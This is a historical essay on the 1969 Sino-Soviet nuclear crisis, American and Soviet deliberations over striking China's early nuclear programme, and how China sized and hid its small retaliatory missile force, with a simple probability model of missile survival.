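Moscow wanted talks, and the threats were probably meant to hurry China towards them. On 21 March Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, tried to reach Mao on the direct line left over from the alliance. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Zhou was appalled at this treatment. But the Soviet embassy was still asking for Mao's number the next day, just as Chinese scouts were reporting Soviet troop movements near Zhenbao, and Zhou thought the Soviets might seize the island within hours. He advised Mao to refuse telephone contact and tell Moscow to use formal diplomatic channels. Mao agreed and added, "Immediately prepare to hold diplomatic negotiations."

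No negotiations followed. Moscow proposed border talks on 29 March and again on 11 April, and Beijing answered that it should "please calm down a little". In a 3 April report to Mao, which Chen and Wilson include, Zhou called Soviet conduct at the border "an empty show of strength" and proposed letting the Soviet artillery fire for a few days and then hitting back suddenly. His advice suggests that he did not expect a nuclear attack.

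No Chinese document explains why the leaders dismissed the threats, but Gerson suggests some plausible reasons. Each side had attacked once, so Beijing could consider the two sides even. Moscow also kept asking for talks, which made it look unlikely to start a war. A party congress took up most of April, and a Soviet menace helped rally the delegates. The denials must have strengthened the impression that Moscow was bluffing.

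On 24 May China finally agreed to talks in principle, but only if Moscow first admitted that the old border treaties were unequal, which it had refused to do in 1964. In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised strikes on Chinese nuclear plants. Moscow again denied that it was preparing an attack.

### Why August was different

On 13 August Soviet troops with tanks, armoured carriers and two helicopters ambushed a Chinese unit at Tielieketi in Xinjiang, the far western region where China tested its nuclear weapons. A Soviet official later said the attack was meant to show Beijing that it could not get away with further provocations. In July a report to the Chinese leadership had called a major war unlikely, and Mao had apparently agreed. But Chinese leaders thought the August attack revealed aggressive Soviet plans. They could explain the battle of 15 March as revenge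 for the fighting on 2 March, but they saw no such excuse for this attack.

Five days later Boris Davydov, a KGB officer serving as a Soviet diplomat in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman, a middle-ranking State Department official. Davydov asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman said he could not predict the exact response, but that Washington would be seriously concerned and would want to keep out of the conflict. Moscow also put the question to foreign communist parties, including those of Australia, Finland and Italy. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was helping to intimidate China, testing the American reaction to a real plan, or both. Soviet officials were divided about a strike.

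On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been asking East European governments how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear programme. Newspapers published the story the next day. Helms did not mention that the Soviets had asked the Americans too.

Gerson thinks this disclosure did most to change Beijing's mind. A government risks nothing by making a threat in a radio broadcast, and it can deny the threat later. Asking other governments about a particular operation suggests a real plan, because a state looks foolish if it asks and then does nothing. Chinese leaders probably also reasoned that Washington would not have published the reports unless it took them seriously. Consulting other governments made Moscow's threat more believable, but it also let the United States decide when to make the threat public.

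The timing does not fit this explanation perfectly. On 26 June a Chinese statement already cited an American newspaper report that Moscow was sounding out Washington and others about nuclear war in the Far East. Gerson treats two orders as responses to Helms, but one of them, which set up a national air-defence group under Zhou, was dated 27 August. Beijing was twelve hours ahead of Washington, so that order was probably written before the news arrived.

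The other order, dated 28 August, mobilised the border provinces and could have been a response, but most of its nine points, in Chen and Wilson's translation, dealt with disorder inside China, such as factional fighting, stolen weapons and workers who had left their jobs. American analysts thought at the time that the leadership wanted to tighten its control at home as well as prepare for war. The clash at Tielieketi and the bomber exercises had probably prepared Chinese leaders to believe the worst before Helms confirmed their fears.

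### From the airport to the alert

In early September Kosygin was in Hanoi for the funeral of the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh, and asked the Vietnamese to pass on a request to the Chinese for a meeting. By the time Mao agreed, Kosygin had left. He received the answer in Soviet Central Asia and flew back across Siberia to Beijing. Some Chinese leaders feared that the aircraft would be full of commandos, a trick the Soviets had used in Czechoslovakia the year before, so Mao sent troops to the airport.

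Zhou and Kosygin met there on 11 September. Zhou asked about the rumours of an attack and played down China's nuclear weapons, saying the Soviets must know how few it had. He also warned that if the Soviets destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and fight to the end. That meant China would answer even a nuclear strike with the long conventional war its strategy relied on. The two premiers agreed to hold border talks and avoid fighting in the meantime.

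Kosygin said the Soviet Union did not want war, and may have thought this settled the matter. Chinese leaders later reviewed the record and noticed that he had never specifically ruled out a nuclear strike. They also learned that no senior Soviet official had met him at the airport on his return, and took this to mean he had not been speaking for his government. Mao and Lin Biao, the defence minister, decided the visit had been a smokescreen, like the Japanese diplomacy before Pearl Harbor.

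On 16 September a London newspaper printed an article by Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections. It said Soviet missiles were aimed at China's nuclear plants and suggested that the world would learn of any attack only afterwards. It also said there were no visible preparations for war in Moscow. Mao, who was already suspicious, took the article as another reason to prepare for an attack and ordered elite units north.

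Two days later Zhou wrote to Kosygin setting out what they had agreed, including that neither side's forces, "including nuclear forces", would attack the other, and asked for written confirmation. Kosygin's reply of 26 September proposed a date for talks. Zhou complained to his negotiators on 7 October that the reply mentioned orders to Soviet border troops but left out the agreed points. Kosygin's intent is unknown, but Mao and Zhou took the silence about nuclear weapons as a sign that war was near.

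China may also have sent a nuclear signal. It held its first underground nuclear test on 23 September and exploded a hydrogen bomb six days later, which some scholars consider a warning to Moscow. Gerson doubts this because China usually publicised its tests but did not announce these until October, which suggests that it was trying not to provoke the Soviets.

Lin expected an attack on 1 October, China's National Day. He had aircraft moved away from Beijing and obstacles put on runways, and he proposed emptying a large reservoir so that the Soviets could not blow up its dam. Zhou objected that this would flood the communities downstream. On the holiday, Mao told a North Korean visitor on the gate above Tiananmen Square that the border had been quiet for ten days and that China did not want war.

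When no attack came, the leaders concluded that it was still coming and now expected it on the eve of the border talks. Mao remarked that a single atom bomb could kill many of them if they all stayed in Beijing. On 14 October the party's central committee advised the leadership to leave the capital by the 20th. Mao went to Wuhan and Lin to Suzhou, while Zhou stayed in charge in Beijing.

Lin was in Suzhou when he ordered the armed forces onto alert and told the Second Artillery, which controlled China's nuclear missiles, to prepare for launch. Gerson dates the order to 18 October and Lüthi to the 17th. Both may be right, since some accounts say Lin gave the order on the 17th and General Huang Yongsheng issued it the next day. Gerson knows of no other full alert in the history of China's nuclear forces.

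Lin insisted that only Mao could approve a launch, but had not asked Mao before ordering the alert. According to some accounts, Mao responded on the 19th that the order should be burned. Those accounts should be treated with some caution, because after Lin's fall in 1971 the order was used as evidence that he had been plotting to take power. The order also included the DF-3, a missile that was not yet in service, which showed how little Lin knew about the force he was alerting. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten DF-2s, an older missile, and a handful of bombers.

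Lin stayed awake until the Soviet delegation's plane had landed in Beijing. Talks began on 20 October.

### Successful compellence or confusion?

Gerson calls this a rare case of successful nuclear compellence. China had put off Moscow's request for talks for months, but agreed after a series of Soviet nuclear threats. It also gave up its demand that Moscow first admit that the treaties were unequal. In a November report that Burr summarises, CIA analysts concluded that Beijing had "flinched". But the threats frightened China far more than Moscow probably intended. If the Soviets had detected China's missile alert, they might have taken it for preparations to launch and struck first.

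Lüthi sees much less design in the crisis, and thinks all three governments sent confused signals because none had a settled policy. The Cultural Revolution had wrecked China's diplomatic service and split its leadership. In Moscow, Kosygin had favoured reconciliation with China since 1965, while Brezhnev was more sceptical, so the threats and the offers may have come from different people rather than from one plan. Nixon hoped for better relations with China but had not worked out how to get them.

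Lüthi gives another reason for the airport meeting. On 7 September, while Kosygin's request was on its way or under discussion, the Romanian prime minister told Zhou that Nixon wanted better relations. Lüthi writes that the Chinese agreed to see Kosygin "to whet the appetite of the Americans". Gerson attributes the decision to fear of Moscow, but if Lüthi is right, it was also meant to interest Washington.

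A threat can work without being part of a plan, so both accounts can be partly right. Gerson's view is better supported on the effect of the threats. Chinese leaders were plainly frightened by September and dropped a condition they had insisted on in May. The evidence that Moscow planned it all is weak, and will stay weak while the relevant Soviet archives are closed.

The Soviet threats had only a modest effect. Mao had ordered preparations for negotiations on 22 March, before most of the threats, and China had accepted talks in principle in May. The threats changed when China negotiated and on what terms, but Moscow did not get a settlement. The first round of talks broke down on 11 December, and the two countries did not sign an agreement on the eastern border until 1991.

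### What warned of trouble

The earliest warning sign was the loss of channels of communication. During the Cultural Revolution China had called its ambassadors home. It began sending them out again in May 1969, but among communist countries only Vietnam received one that summer. China therefore had no ambassador in Moscow who could ask what a troop movement or an article meant, and after March it had no telephone line either. Its leaders had to rely on clues such as who had met Kosygin's plane. Communication with Washington was little better. The message Nixon gave the Romanians at the start of August took five weeks to reach Zhou, while the news of Helms's remarks took about a day.

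A second sign was that Moscow kept denying its own threats. In March the denials made the threats easier to dismiss. By September they made the threats harder to dismiss, because Chinese leaders who had heard so many false denials had no reason to believe a true one. Kosygin may well have meant it when he said his country did not want war, but only something more specific, such as the written promise Zhou asked for, might have reassured the Chinese leaders.

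The third was American silence. Nixon told his advisers on 14 August that the United States would not join the Soviets against China, but he did not say so publicly. Elliot Richardson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, mentioned avoiding collusion with Moscow in a speech to political scientists in early September. According to Lüthi, Mao and Zhou still concluded that Washington was backing Moscow and waiting to join the war late, on the winning side, as they believed it had done in both world wars.

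Zhou may have been less sure of this than Mao. In late September he told the French ambassador that the United States had not tried to worsen the Sino-Soviet quarrel and would gain nothing from a war. But he could not infer from this what the Soviet Union would do, and three weeks later China had its missiles on alert.

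## Deciding whether to attack a rival's new nuclear programme

The United States and the Soviet Union each considered destroying China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, and both held back. American officials studied the idea in 1963 and 1964, when China had factories but no bomb. Soviet leaders considered it in 1969, when China had about fifty warheads. Each government sounded out the other before deciding. The comparison is uneven because historians can read much of the American planning but hardly any of the Soviet planning.

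### American plans, 1963–64

President Kennedy expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s, and thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) shows from declassified records that his administration did more than talk about stopping it. In June 1963 William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, told a White House meeting that with Soviet help the Chinese could be handled, even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities". Censors cut those words from the first published record, but they appear in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014).

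That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had listed ways to force China to accept a nuclear test ban. The list ran from diplomatic pressure through sabotage, blockade and a South Korean invasion of North Korea to air attack and a tactical nuclear weapon on a single target. But their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, thought open force unrealistic, because China might sign under threat and break its word later, and an American attack could bring retaliation and a wider war. The Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might make China give in quickly, and assumed that Moscow had more influence in Beijing than Washington did. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, comment that the Chiefs had not grasped how deep the Sino-Soviet split was.

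Kennedy approached Moscow anyway. In May his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, proposed a private exchange about China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin instead complained about an American plan to include West Germany in a NATO missile force. In July Averell Harriman went to Moscow to conclude the test-ban treaty, with instructions to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Kennedy did not define "action", and historians disagree about whether he meant a military strike.

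Khrushchev refused to discuss acting with Washington against China's nuclear programme. He told Harriman that the bomb would make China more restrained, since those who lacked it shouted the loudest. He may have believed this, but he also had political reasons to refuse. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and if word had leaked that he was plotting with the Americans against a communist state, he would have lost standing with other communist parties.

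Taiwan was more willing. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek, asked for American transport and technical help for commando raids on the nuclear sites. Kennedy wondered whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. After the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, he wanted plans based on good intelligence. The CIA and the Pentagon kept studying raids after his death in November. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested looking at a nuclear attack.

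Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was the first civilian official to study a strike in detail. In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Johnson, 1964), he examined several methods and found problems with each.

| Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| American air attack with conventional bombs | It would take a heavy attack, which the United States would have to justify in public |
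| Nationalist air attack | Taiwan lacked the bombers, and American help would be obvious |
| Agents already in China | The United States had none who could do it |
| Airdrop of about 100 Nationalist saboteurs | They could damage a site but probably not destroy it, and would almost certainly die |

Johnson considered the airdrop the most feasible politically, and preferred to keep it for a war that China had started.

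### Would a small Chinese force matter?

In an October 1963 study, Robert Johnson had already questioned whether there was any reason to attack. He argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. American weapons could reach China while Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, so China would be most unlikely to use its weapons first unless it was under serious attack. He expected the harm to be political, because neighbouring governments might accommodate Beijing and India might build its own bomb. The United States could limit both dangers by reassuring its friends in Asia, which would demand much less of it than a war.

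George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, objected that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than China. He also thought Johnson gave too little weight to the effect of a strike on other countries tempted to build a bomb. In October 1964, a Pentagon office forecast that by 1980 any serious conflict with China would put 100 million American lives at risk.

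Burr and Richelson judge that the forecasts of Chinese caution proved much more accurate than Kennedy's fears. Gerson found that nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on the ambush at Zhenbao, so it does little to undermine those forecasts.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China test a bomb than for the United States to attack China's nuclear sites alone and unprovoked. If war broke out for other reasons, he could still bomb the sites. He was also running for re-election as the peace candidate, and wanted no confrontation with China over Vietnam. But he approved another approach to Moscow. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that a Chinese bomb would not matter against either superpower. China tested one on 16 October.

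### The evidence for a Soviet debate

By 1969 Soviet leaders took the matter more seriously. Historians have no minutes of their discussions, and the best-known account comes from *Breaking with Moscow*, a memoir by Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who defected in 1978. Shevchenko wrote that he heard from a colleague that the defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, wanted to use multi-megaton bombs to get rid of the Chinese threat "once and for all". He also recalled a later conversation with General Nikolai Ogarkov, who thought that a massive nuclear attack would mean world war and that a small one would draw the Soviet Union into an endless guerrilla war. By Shevchenko's account, the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, could not agree for months.

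The documents from 1969 are mostly American records of what Soviet officials told foreigners. Burr summarises one from 5 September in which Shevchenko, then still a loyal diplomat, told an American that the Chinese were wrong to think Moscow would not use large nuclear weapons. The Soviet military attaché in Tehran said his country would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons if China attacked with major forces, which was a threat to retaliate, not a plan to strike first. Both men spoke while Moscow was trying to frighten Beijing, so their statements are poor evidence of what Soviet leaders intended.

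In late August American intelligence also noticed that Soviet aircraft in the Far East had stopped flying. Air forces sometimes do this before an attack, to get as many aircraft ready as possible, but grounding them would also have made a bluff more convincing. The evidence shows that Soviet officials considered a strike and may have prepared for one. It does not support the claim in some later accounts that the leadership had decided on a massive nuclear attack.

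Dobrynin is also said to have told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, on 20 August that the Soviet Union intended to strike. This is hard to believe, because three weeks later Kissinger was still arguing with the State Department over how seriously to take Davydov's lunchtime question about such an attack. He would hardly have needed to if the ambassador had already told him.

### The risks of a strike

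An attacker has to find its targets before it can destroy them, and American analysts knew they could not be sure of finding China's. In their July 1963 estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), they admitted substantial gaps in their information. In April 1964, Robert Johnson knew of two production sites, a plutonium reactor at Baotou and an unfinished uranium plant at Lanzhou, and warned that there might be more.

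American planners had considered sending commandos to Baotou, which they believed was making plutonium, but the plant made nuclear fuel components. The plant at Lanzhou had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, and workers at a third site, Jiuquan, were already making the nuclear parts of the first bomb. Even a perfect raid on Baotou that spring would probably not have stopped the October test. The Americans discovered their mistake only when they found uranium in the radioactive debris from the explosion.

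Moscow started with better information, because Soviet experts had helped plan some of the plants. But they had left in 1960, and by 1969 an attacker would have had to find bombs, aircraft and missiles as well as factories. No available Soviet document shows how many of these targets Moscow believed it could find.

The more weapons China built, the more were likely to survive a strike. Robert Johnson had pointed out that once China had a stockpile, an attack on its factories might not remove the danger. The attacker would also have to hit airfields and missile sites, which was an argument for acting early if at all. He thought that after a conventional raid China would keep its remaining bombs to deter another raid. A nuclear attack of the kind Grechko reportedly wanted would have given China much less reason to hold back. It is not known how many weapons the Soviet leaders expected to survive,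 but Moscow had more to fear from them than Washington did, because Soviet cities in the Far East were close to China.

Washington also expected a conventional response. Johnson feared that China would attack Taiwan, which would force the United States to either fight a larger war or abandon an ally's interests. China's nuclear sites lay deep inland, so Beijing or Moscow might mistake a raid on them for the start of a general offensive.

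For Moscow this risk was much greater, because the Soviet Union shared a long land border with China. In the summer of 1969 Zhou Enlai told a Pakistani visitor that China would answer a pre-emptive attack with a war that would "know no boundaries". Ogarkov's reported fear of endless fighting suggests that at least some Soviet officers believed such threats. Fear of a war like this is the best-supported explanation for Soviet restraint, though the evidence is limited to a memoir and the long shared border.

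Each government also had to consider the other superpower. Johnson thought that the Soviet Union would probably not fight for China's factories if the Americans used conventional bombs and kept away from the Soviet border. He doubted that Moscow would promise this in advance, but wanted clear signs of it before any attack. Another State Department official, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, suggested in October 1963 that a modest Chinese force might even suit the United States if it threatened the Soviet Union but not America. In a triangle, a state may object less to a rival's new weapon if the third power has more to fear from it.

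Finally, China could rebuild after a strike, which Johnson estimated would put the plants out of action for perhaps four or five years. China would then probably put new ones underground behind stronger air defences, and the United States would have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions. To stop the programme for longer, the United States would have to destroy the research laboratories and probably kill the scientists, which he thought would be even harder to justify. State Department specialists reasoned the same way in June 1969, when they called a Soviet strike unlikely because it could not permanently remove the Chinese threat. It is unknown whether Soviet leaders shared this reasoning.

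In 1964 the strongest argument against an attack was that the United States could tolerate a small Chinese nuclear force, so attacking was not worth the risks. Moscow may never have reached that conclusion. But it had been demanding border talks since March 1969, and it had less reason to attack once China agreed in September to hold them.

### What Nixon decided in August

On 14 August 1969 Nixon told the National Security Council, his senior advisers on foreign policy, that he would not join the Soviets against China. Kissinger later wrote that Nixon considered the Soviet Union more aggressive than China and thought it was against American interests to let China be crushed. Nixon said this in private, four days before Davydov put his question, so it was neither a reply to a Soviet threat nor a warning to the Soviets. He did not promise to do anything if they attacked China.

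His officials disagreed about how likely an attack was and how much it would matter. A few days after the meeting, Allen Whiting, a China scholar with access to secret intelligence, told Kissinger that the Soviet deployments pointed to an early offensive, perhaps with nuclear weapons. He urged the administration to discourage an attack and to assure Beijing that it was not colluding with Moscow. According to Burr, Whiting's briefing led to secret planning for a Sino-Soviet war.

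William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, was calmer. On 28 August he wrote that a limited war would be "by no means a disaster" for the United States and might solve the problem of China's bomb. Kissinger called the analysis first-rate. The State Department's academic consultants were less hopeful, and argued in a discussion recorded the next day that a Soviet strike could strengthen Mao and unsettle Asia and Europe.

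On 10 September, Secretary of State William Rogers put the chance of a Soviet strike at less than even and treated Davydov's question as a curiosity. Kissinger wrote in a margin that the Soviets would not ask such things lightly. Two of Kissinger's staff worried Moscow might conclude that Washington would tacitly accept an attack.

The journalist Patrick Tyler has argued that Nixon himself seriously considered giving a Soviet strike his tacit support. That is hard to reconcile with what Nixon told the National Security Council, though Hyland's memorandum shows that people close to Kissinger saw advantages in a strike.

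### The October alert

On 13 October 1969 American forces began a secret worldwide alert. Nixon and Kissinger had ordered it without telling even the top commanders its purpose. Over the next two and a half weeks the air force readied its bombers, the navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could, and aircraft carriers changed course without notice. In the last week of October, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew over northern Alaska.

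Nixon and Kissinger later encouraged the idea that they had protected China. In a 1985 interview Nixon recalled that "we had to let the Soviets know we would not tolerate" an attack on China's nuclear forces. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the administration had raised its profile to show that it was not indifferent to the Soviet threats. Neither man mentioned the alert in these statements, and both made them long afterwards.

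Records from the time suggest that the alert was about Vietnam. Nixon wanted Moscow to press North Vietnam for concessions, and hoped to make the Soviets fear he might do something reckless. He had been threatening drastic action after 1 November, but in late September he shelved the plan to bomb and mine North Vietnam, partly because he feared it would inflame the anti-war protests due that autumn. The alert took its place. On 17 October Kissinger told Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, that the signals were meant "to jar" the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. The navy also shadowed Soviet merchant ships bound for the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong, which fits an effort to apply pressure over Vietnam better than an effort to protect China.

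The timing also suggests that the alert was not meant to deter a Soviet attack on China. It began a week before the Sino-Soviet border talks, and the B-52s did not fly over Alaska until after the talks had opened. The Pentagon wanted the Soviets to notice the measures but not to find them threatening. If Nixon meant to deter an attack on China, he never told Moscow so. The claim that Washington threatened on 15 October to destroy some 130 Soviet cities if Moscow attacked China comes from accounts written decades later.

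The alert could still have made Soviet leaders more cautious about China, whatever Nixon intended. It could also have alarmed them, because China put its own missiles on alert in the same week. If they had detected both alerts, they might have suspected that the United States and China were acting together, although the two had no direct contact.

No available document proves that American opposition stopped a Soviet strike. In *On China* (2011), Kissinger concluded that the Soviet Union had come much closer to attacking than he had realised, and that it held off largely because it was unsure how the United States would react. If he was right, Washington helped to protect China by leaving its intentions unclear.

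## Sizing forces against two opponents

Each of the three governments had to prepare for two possible enemies on a single budget. China could match neither superpower, so it built a few missiles, hid them, and counted on its size to make any invasion a long one. The Soviet Union added what amounted to a second army in Asia. The United States saved money because it stopped planning to fight both enemies at once.

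### What China built

China set off its first nuclear device on top of a tower and had no way to deliver it. A bomber dropped a weapon in a test in May 1965, and a DF-2A missile carried a live nuclear warhead in October 1966. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), by the Chinese political scientist Wu Riqiang, follows the later weapons one by one and is the main source for the table.

| Weapon | Range | Date | What it could reach | Main weakness |
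|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-6 bomber | 5,760 km | Late 1960s | Soviet Far East, Japan | Slow and easy to shoot down |
| DF-2A | 1,250 km | 1966 | US bases in Japan and South Korea, a few Soviet Far Eastern cities | Once fuelled, had to be fired within hours |
| DF-3 | 2,650 km | 1971 | US bases in the Philippines, much of Soviet Asia | At first took four hours to prepare |
| DF-4 | 4,750 km | Design completed 1983 | Targets deeper in the Soviet Union | Crews had to bring it out of a cave and fuel it |
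| DF-5 | 12,000 km | 1981 | Moscow and part of the continental United States | Fixed silo, liquid fuel |
| DF-21 | 1,700 km | First flight 1985 | Targets near China | Short range |
| JL-1 (submarine) | 1,700 km | Successful submarine tests 1987 | Targets near the submarine | The submarine was noisy and never went on patrol |

China's nuclear arsenal grew slowly. Fravel and Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, cite estimates of 75 warheads ten years after the first test and perhaps 151 in 1985, about half as many as Britain or France had. In 1984 American military intelligence counted about 110 DF-3 missiles, eight DF-4s and two DF-5s, and only the DF-5s could reach the continental United States.

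China needed only one set of missiles for its two enemies. A DF-3 that could hit an American base in the Philippines could also hit a Soviet city from a different launch site. Soviet planners found that armies are much harder to switch between fronts.

The count also overstates the force's strength, because for years the Second Artillery could hardly operate what it had. In July 1967 the military leadership appointed General Xiang Shouzhi to command it, but he had still not heard of the appointment when his opponents denounced him 43 days later. The factory that made a guidance component for the DF-5 produced seven from 1971 to 1977, then five in the first half of 1978. The missile troops first launched a missile without outside technicians in March 1977. Even then, each year's discharge of trained soldiers left the force unable to operate its missiles for about six months, a problem that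 commanders solved only around 1980.

### A force for retaliation only

After its first nuclear test in 1964, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. This pledge limited the forces it needed, because a government that intends only to retaliate does not need nuclear shells for the battlefield or enough accurate missiles to destroy an enemy's missiles. Mao reportedly told the French writer André Malraux that six atomic bombs would be enough to keep his cities safe. Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, set a similarly modest requirement. In 1983 he told the Canadian prime minister that if the superpowers wanted to destroy China, "they themselves will also suffer some retaliation".

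Relying on a small force, some of which might survive an attack and retaliate, is called *minimum deterrence*. Not everyone accepts the label for China. Fravel and Medeiros prefer "assured retaliation", because Chinese leaders wanted weapons that would survive an attack and did not much care how few there were. Wu replies that nothing was assured. He lists four ways to make retaliation certain:

- build so many weapons that some must survive;
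- keep at least one very quiet submarine at sea;
- hold missiles in silos ready to fire as soon as an attack is detected;
- keep mobile missiles constantly moving at random.

China did none of these. It kept most warheads away from their missiles in peacetime, which reduced the risk of an accident or mutiny but left the force dependent on days, or at least hours, of warning before an attack. Wu concludes that Chinese leaders put political control ahead of survival.

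China's leaders accepted a very weak nuclear force for a long time, although they had enough nuclear material to build a larger one. Fravel and Medeiros attribute this first to the beliefs of Mao and Deng, which nobody in the armed forces could safely question, and then to a shortage of people qualified to question them. Washington and Moscow had whole institutions devoted to making the case for more weapons. In China, the Academy of Military Sciences went from a staff of 1,000 before the Cultural Revolution to an authorised 300 by 1969, and the Second Artillery did not set up a headquarters research office until 1978.

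China tried to make up for its small number of missiles by hiding them. In 1978 Deng spoke of using modern weapons to fight a guerrilla war. Crews were to keep their missiles in caves and tunnels, disperse them to camouflaged sites if war threatened, and drive to the launch sites when the order came. Later, crews would stop and cover their launch vehicles when a foreign satellite was due overhead. A much larger network of missile tunnels, the "Great Wall Project", took more than ten years and was finished only in 1995, so it did little for China during the years of the triangle.

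The Chinese government also tried to put its industry out of reach. From 1964 it built factories in the mountains of the south-west and north-west, a programme it called the Third Front. At first it feared American bombing of the coast. After 1969 the Soviet army threatened the industrial north-east as well, and only the deep interior was far from both enemies. The programme took about two-fifths of the state's construction investment until 1980. Much of this was wasted, because factories scattered along remote valleys were expensive to supply. In the cities, residents dug air-raid tunnels.

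Even after China deployed the DF-3, its main deterrent against invasion was still the threat of the long conventional war described earlier. In 1978 Deng dismissed the danger of a Soviet invasion by citing China's territory, its population and its experience of long wars, and called its atomic bombs few and "symbolic". This threat worked much better against the Soviet Union, which shared a long land border with China, than against the United States, which could attack from the air and had no need to occupy territory.

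### The chance that one missile survives

Suppose an enemy attacks *n* missiles and destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is pⁿ, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − pⁿ.

If *p* is 0.9, at least one missile survives an attack on ten about 65 per cent of the time. That chance rises to 88 per cent with 20 missiles and 93 per cent with 25, roughly the number of DF-3s that China had in the mid-1970s. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying all 20, an attacker would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of destroying each one, and no planner could promise that against missiles hidden in mountains.

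Hiding missiles better can be worth as much as building more. Ten missiles that each have a one-in-five chance of surviving give an 89 per cent chance that at least one will, slightly better than twenty that each have a one-in-ten chance. But if better enemy intelligence raises *p*, each missile's chance of being destroyed, from 0.9 to 0.99, the chance that at least one of the twenty survives falls from 88 per cent to 18.

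The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that China's missiles would fail independently, because they shared several weaknesses. They could be fired only from sites surveyed in advance, so an enemy that knew every site could prevent the launch of missiles it had never found. Their crews depended on radio links that a first strike could knock out, and China had no radar to warn of incoming missiles. For the half of each year when the crews were untrained, extra missiles would not have helped.

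To see how much this matters, keep the average the same, so that each missile still has a 90 per cent chance of being put out of action. But now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that some common failure disables the entire force, and that if it does not, the attack destroys each missile independently with probability 0.8. (Half of 1 plus half of 0.8 is 0.9.)

| Missiles | At least one can retaliate, if independent | At least one can retaliate, with the common failure |
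|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

The common failure keeps the chance from rising above 50 per cent, however many missiles China builds. China would do better to spend the money on a second communications network, or on missiles that can fire from unprepared ground.

A shared weakness makes a disastrous strike more likely for the attacker, as well as a perfect one. On average, two missiles out of 20 survive in both versions. But the chance that five or more survive is about 4 per cent if each missile's survival is independent and 19 per cent with the common failure, because the survivors all turn up together in the cases where the failure does not happen.

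An attacker's warheads can share the same error. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) examines a Soviet strike on the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles, which sat in concrete silos. Two warheads per silo, each 75 per cent reliable, would have a 72 per cent chance of destroying it. If errors were random from one warhead to the next, they would largely average out over 2,000 warheads. But an error in the map or in the model of the earth's gravity would push many warheads off target in the same direction. For an error shared by the whole force, the attack provides "only a single trial". No government can rehearse such an attack, and a leader who understood this would distrust any precise forecast of success.

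Nobody knows the true values for China. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) uses a simplified model of a Soviet first strike in 1984 and finds that Chinese retaliation was far from assured, even though China had well over a hundred missiles by then.

### Did the uncertainty protect China?

Wu answers that it did, from about 1974. Before then neither superpower believed that China could retaliate. Vitaly Shlykov, who oversaw Soviet military intelligence estimates in the early 1970s, recalled that Moscow did not fear China's nuclear potential then. In August 1971 Kissinger told the National Security Council that the United States had no ability to disarm the Soviet Union, "but we do have some against China". In a 1974 estimate, American intelligence credited China with "a modest but credible" ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union. A Soviet specialist, Colonel Viktor Stefashin, also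 dated China's first substantial nuclear force to 1974.

The DF-3 missile convinced foreign analysts that China could retaliate, because it was mobile and China hid it. This was enough even though China had only about 25 of them and each needed hours of preparation and a convoy of trucks. Chinese leaders took ten years longer to be convinced because they knew how badly the crews were trained. Foreign analysts couldn't see that, and assumed that whatever China had deployed would work. Wu thinks this gap in perception helped to keep the peace, since each side overrated the other and was careful.

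This argument leaves out the years when China was in most danger. In 1964 and 1969, China's enemies held back from attacking it even though they believed they could disarm it. Wu himself attributes Soviet restraint in 1969 to the prospect of a long conventional war. China's nuclear force deterred nobody that year, and by 1974 there may have been little threat of attack left for it to deter.

A different explanation is that China was safe mainly because its enemies were divided. Moscow had refused to help Kennedy against the Chinese nuclear programme, and in 1969 it could not be sure how Washington would react if it attacked China itself. After Nixon went to Beijing, Moscow had to assume that an attack would push China and the United States closer together. On this view, diplomacy was already protecting China by the time the DF-3 arrived.

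This reasoning also has a gap, because a quarrel between two enemies does not physically prevent either from attacking. Nor was fear of Moscow the main reason Washington held back in 1964.

The danger to China should have eased by 1972 if division protected it, and by about 1974 if the missiles did. These dates are too close together, and the Soviet records too thin, to choose between the two explanations with any confidence. No document shows a Soviet leader giving up an attack after 1974 because of the DF-3, and there is no good evidence that anyone in power proposed one. Fravel and Medeiros explain well why Chinese leaders thought a small force would deter, but they do not show that it did.

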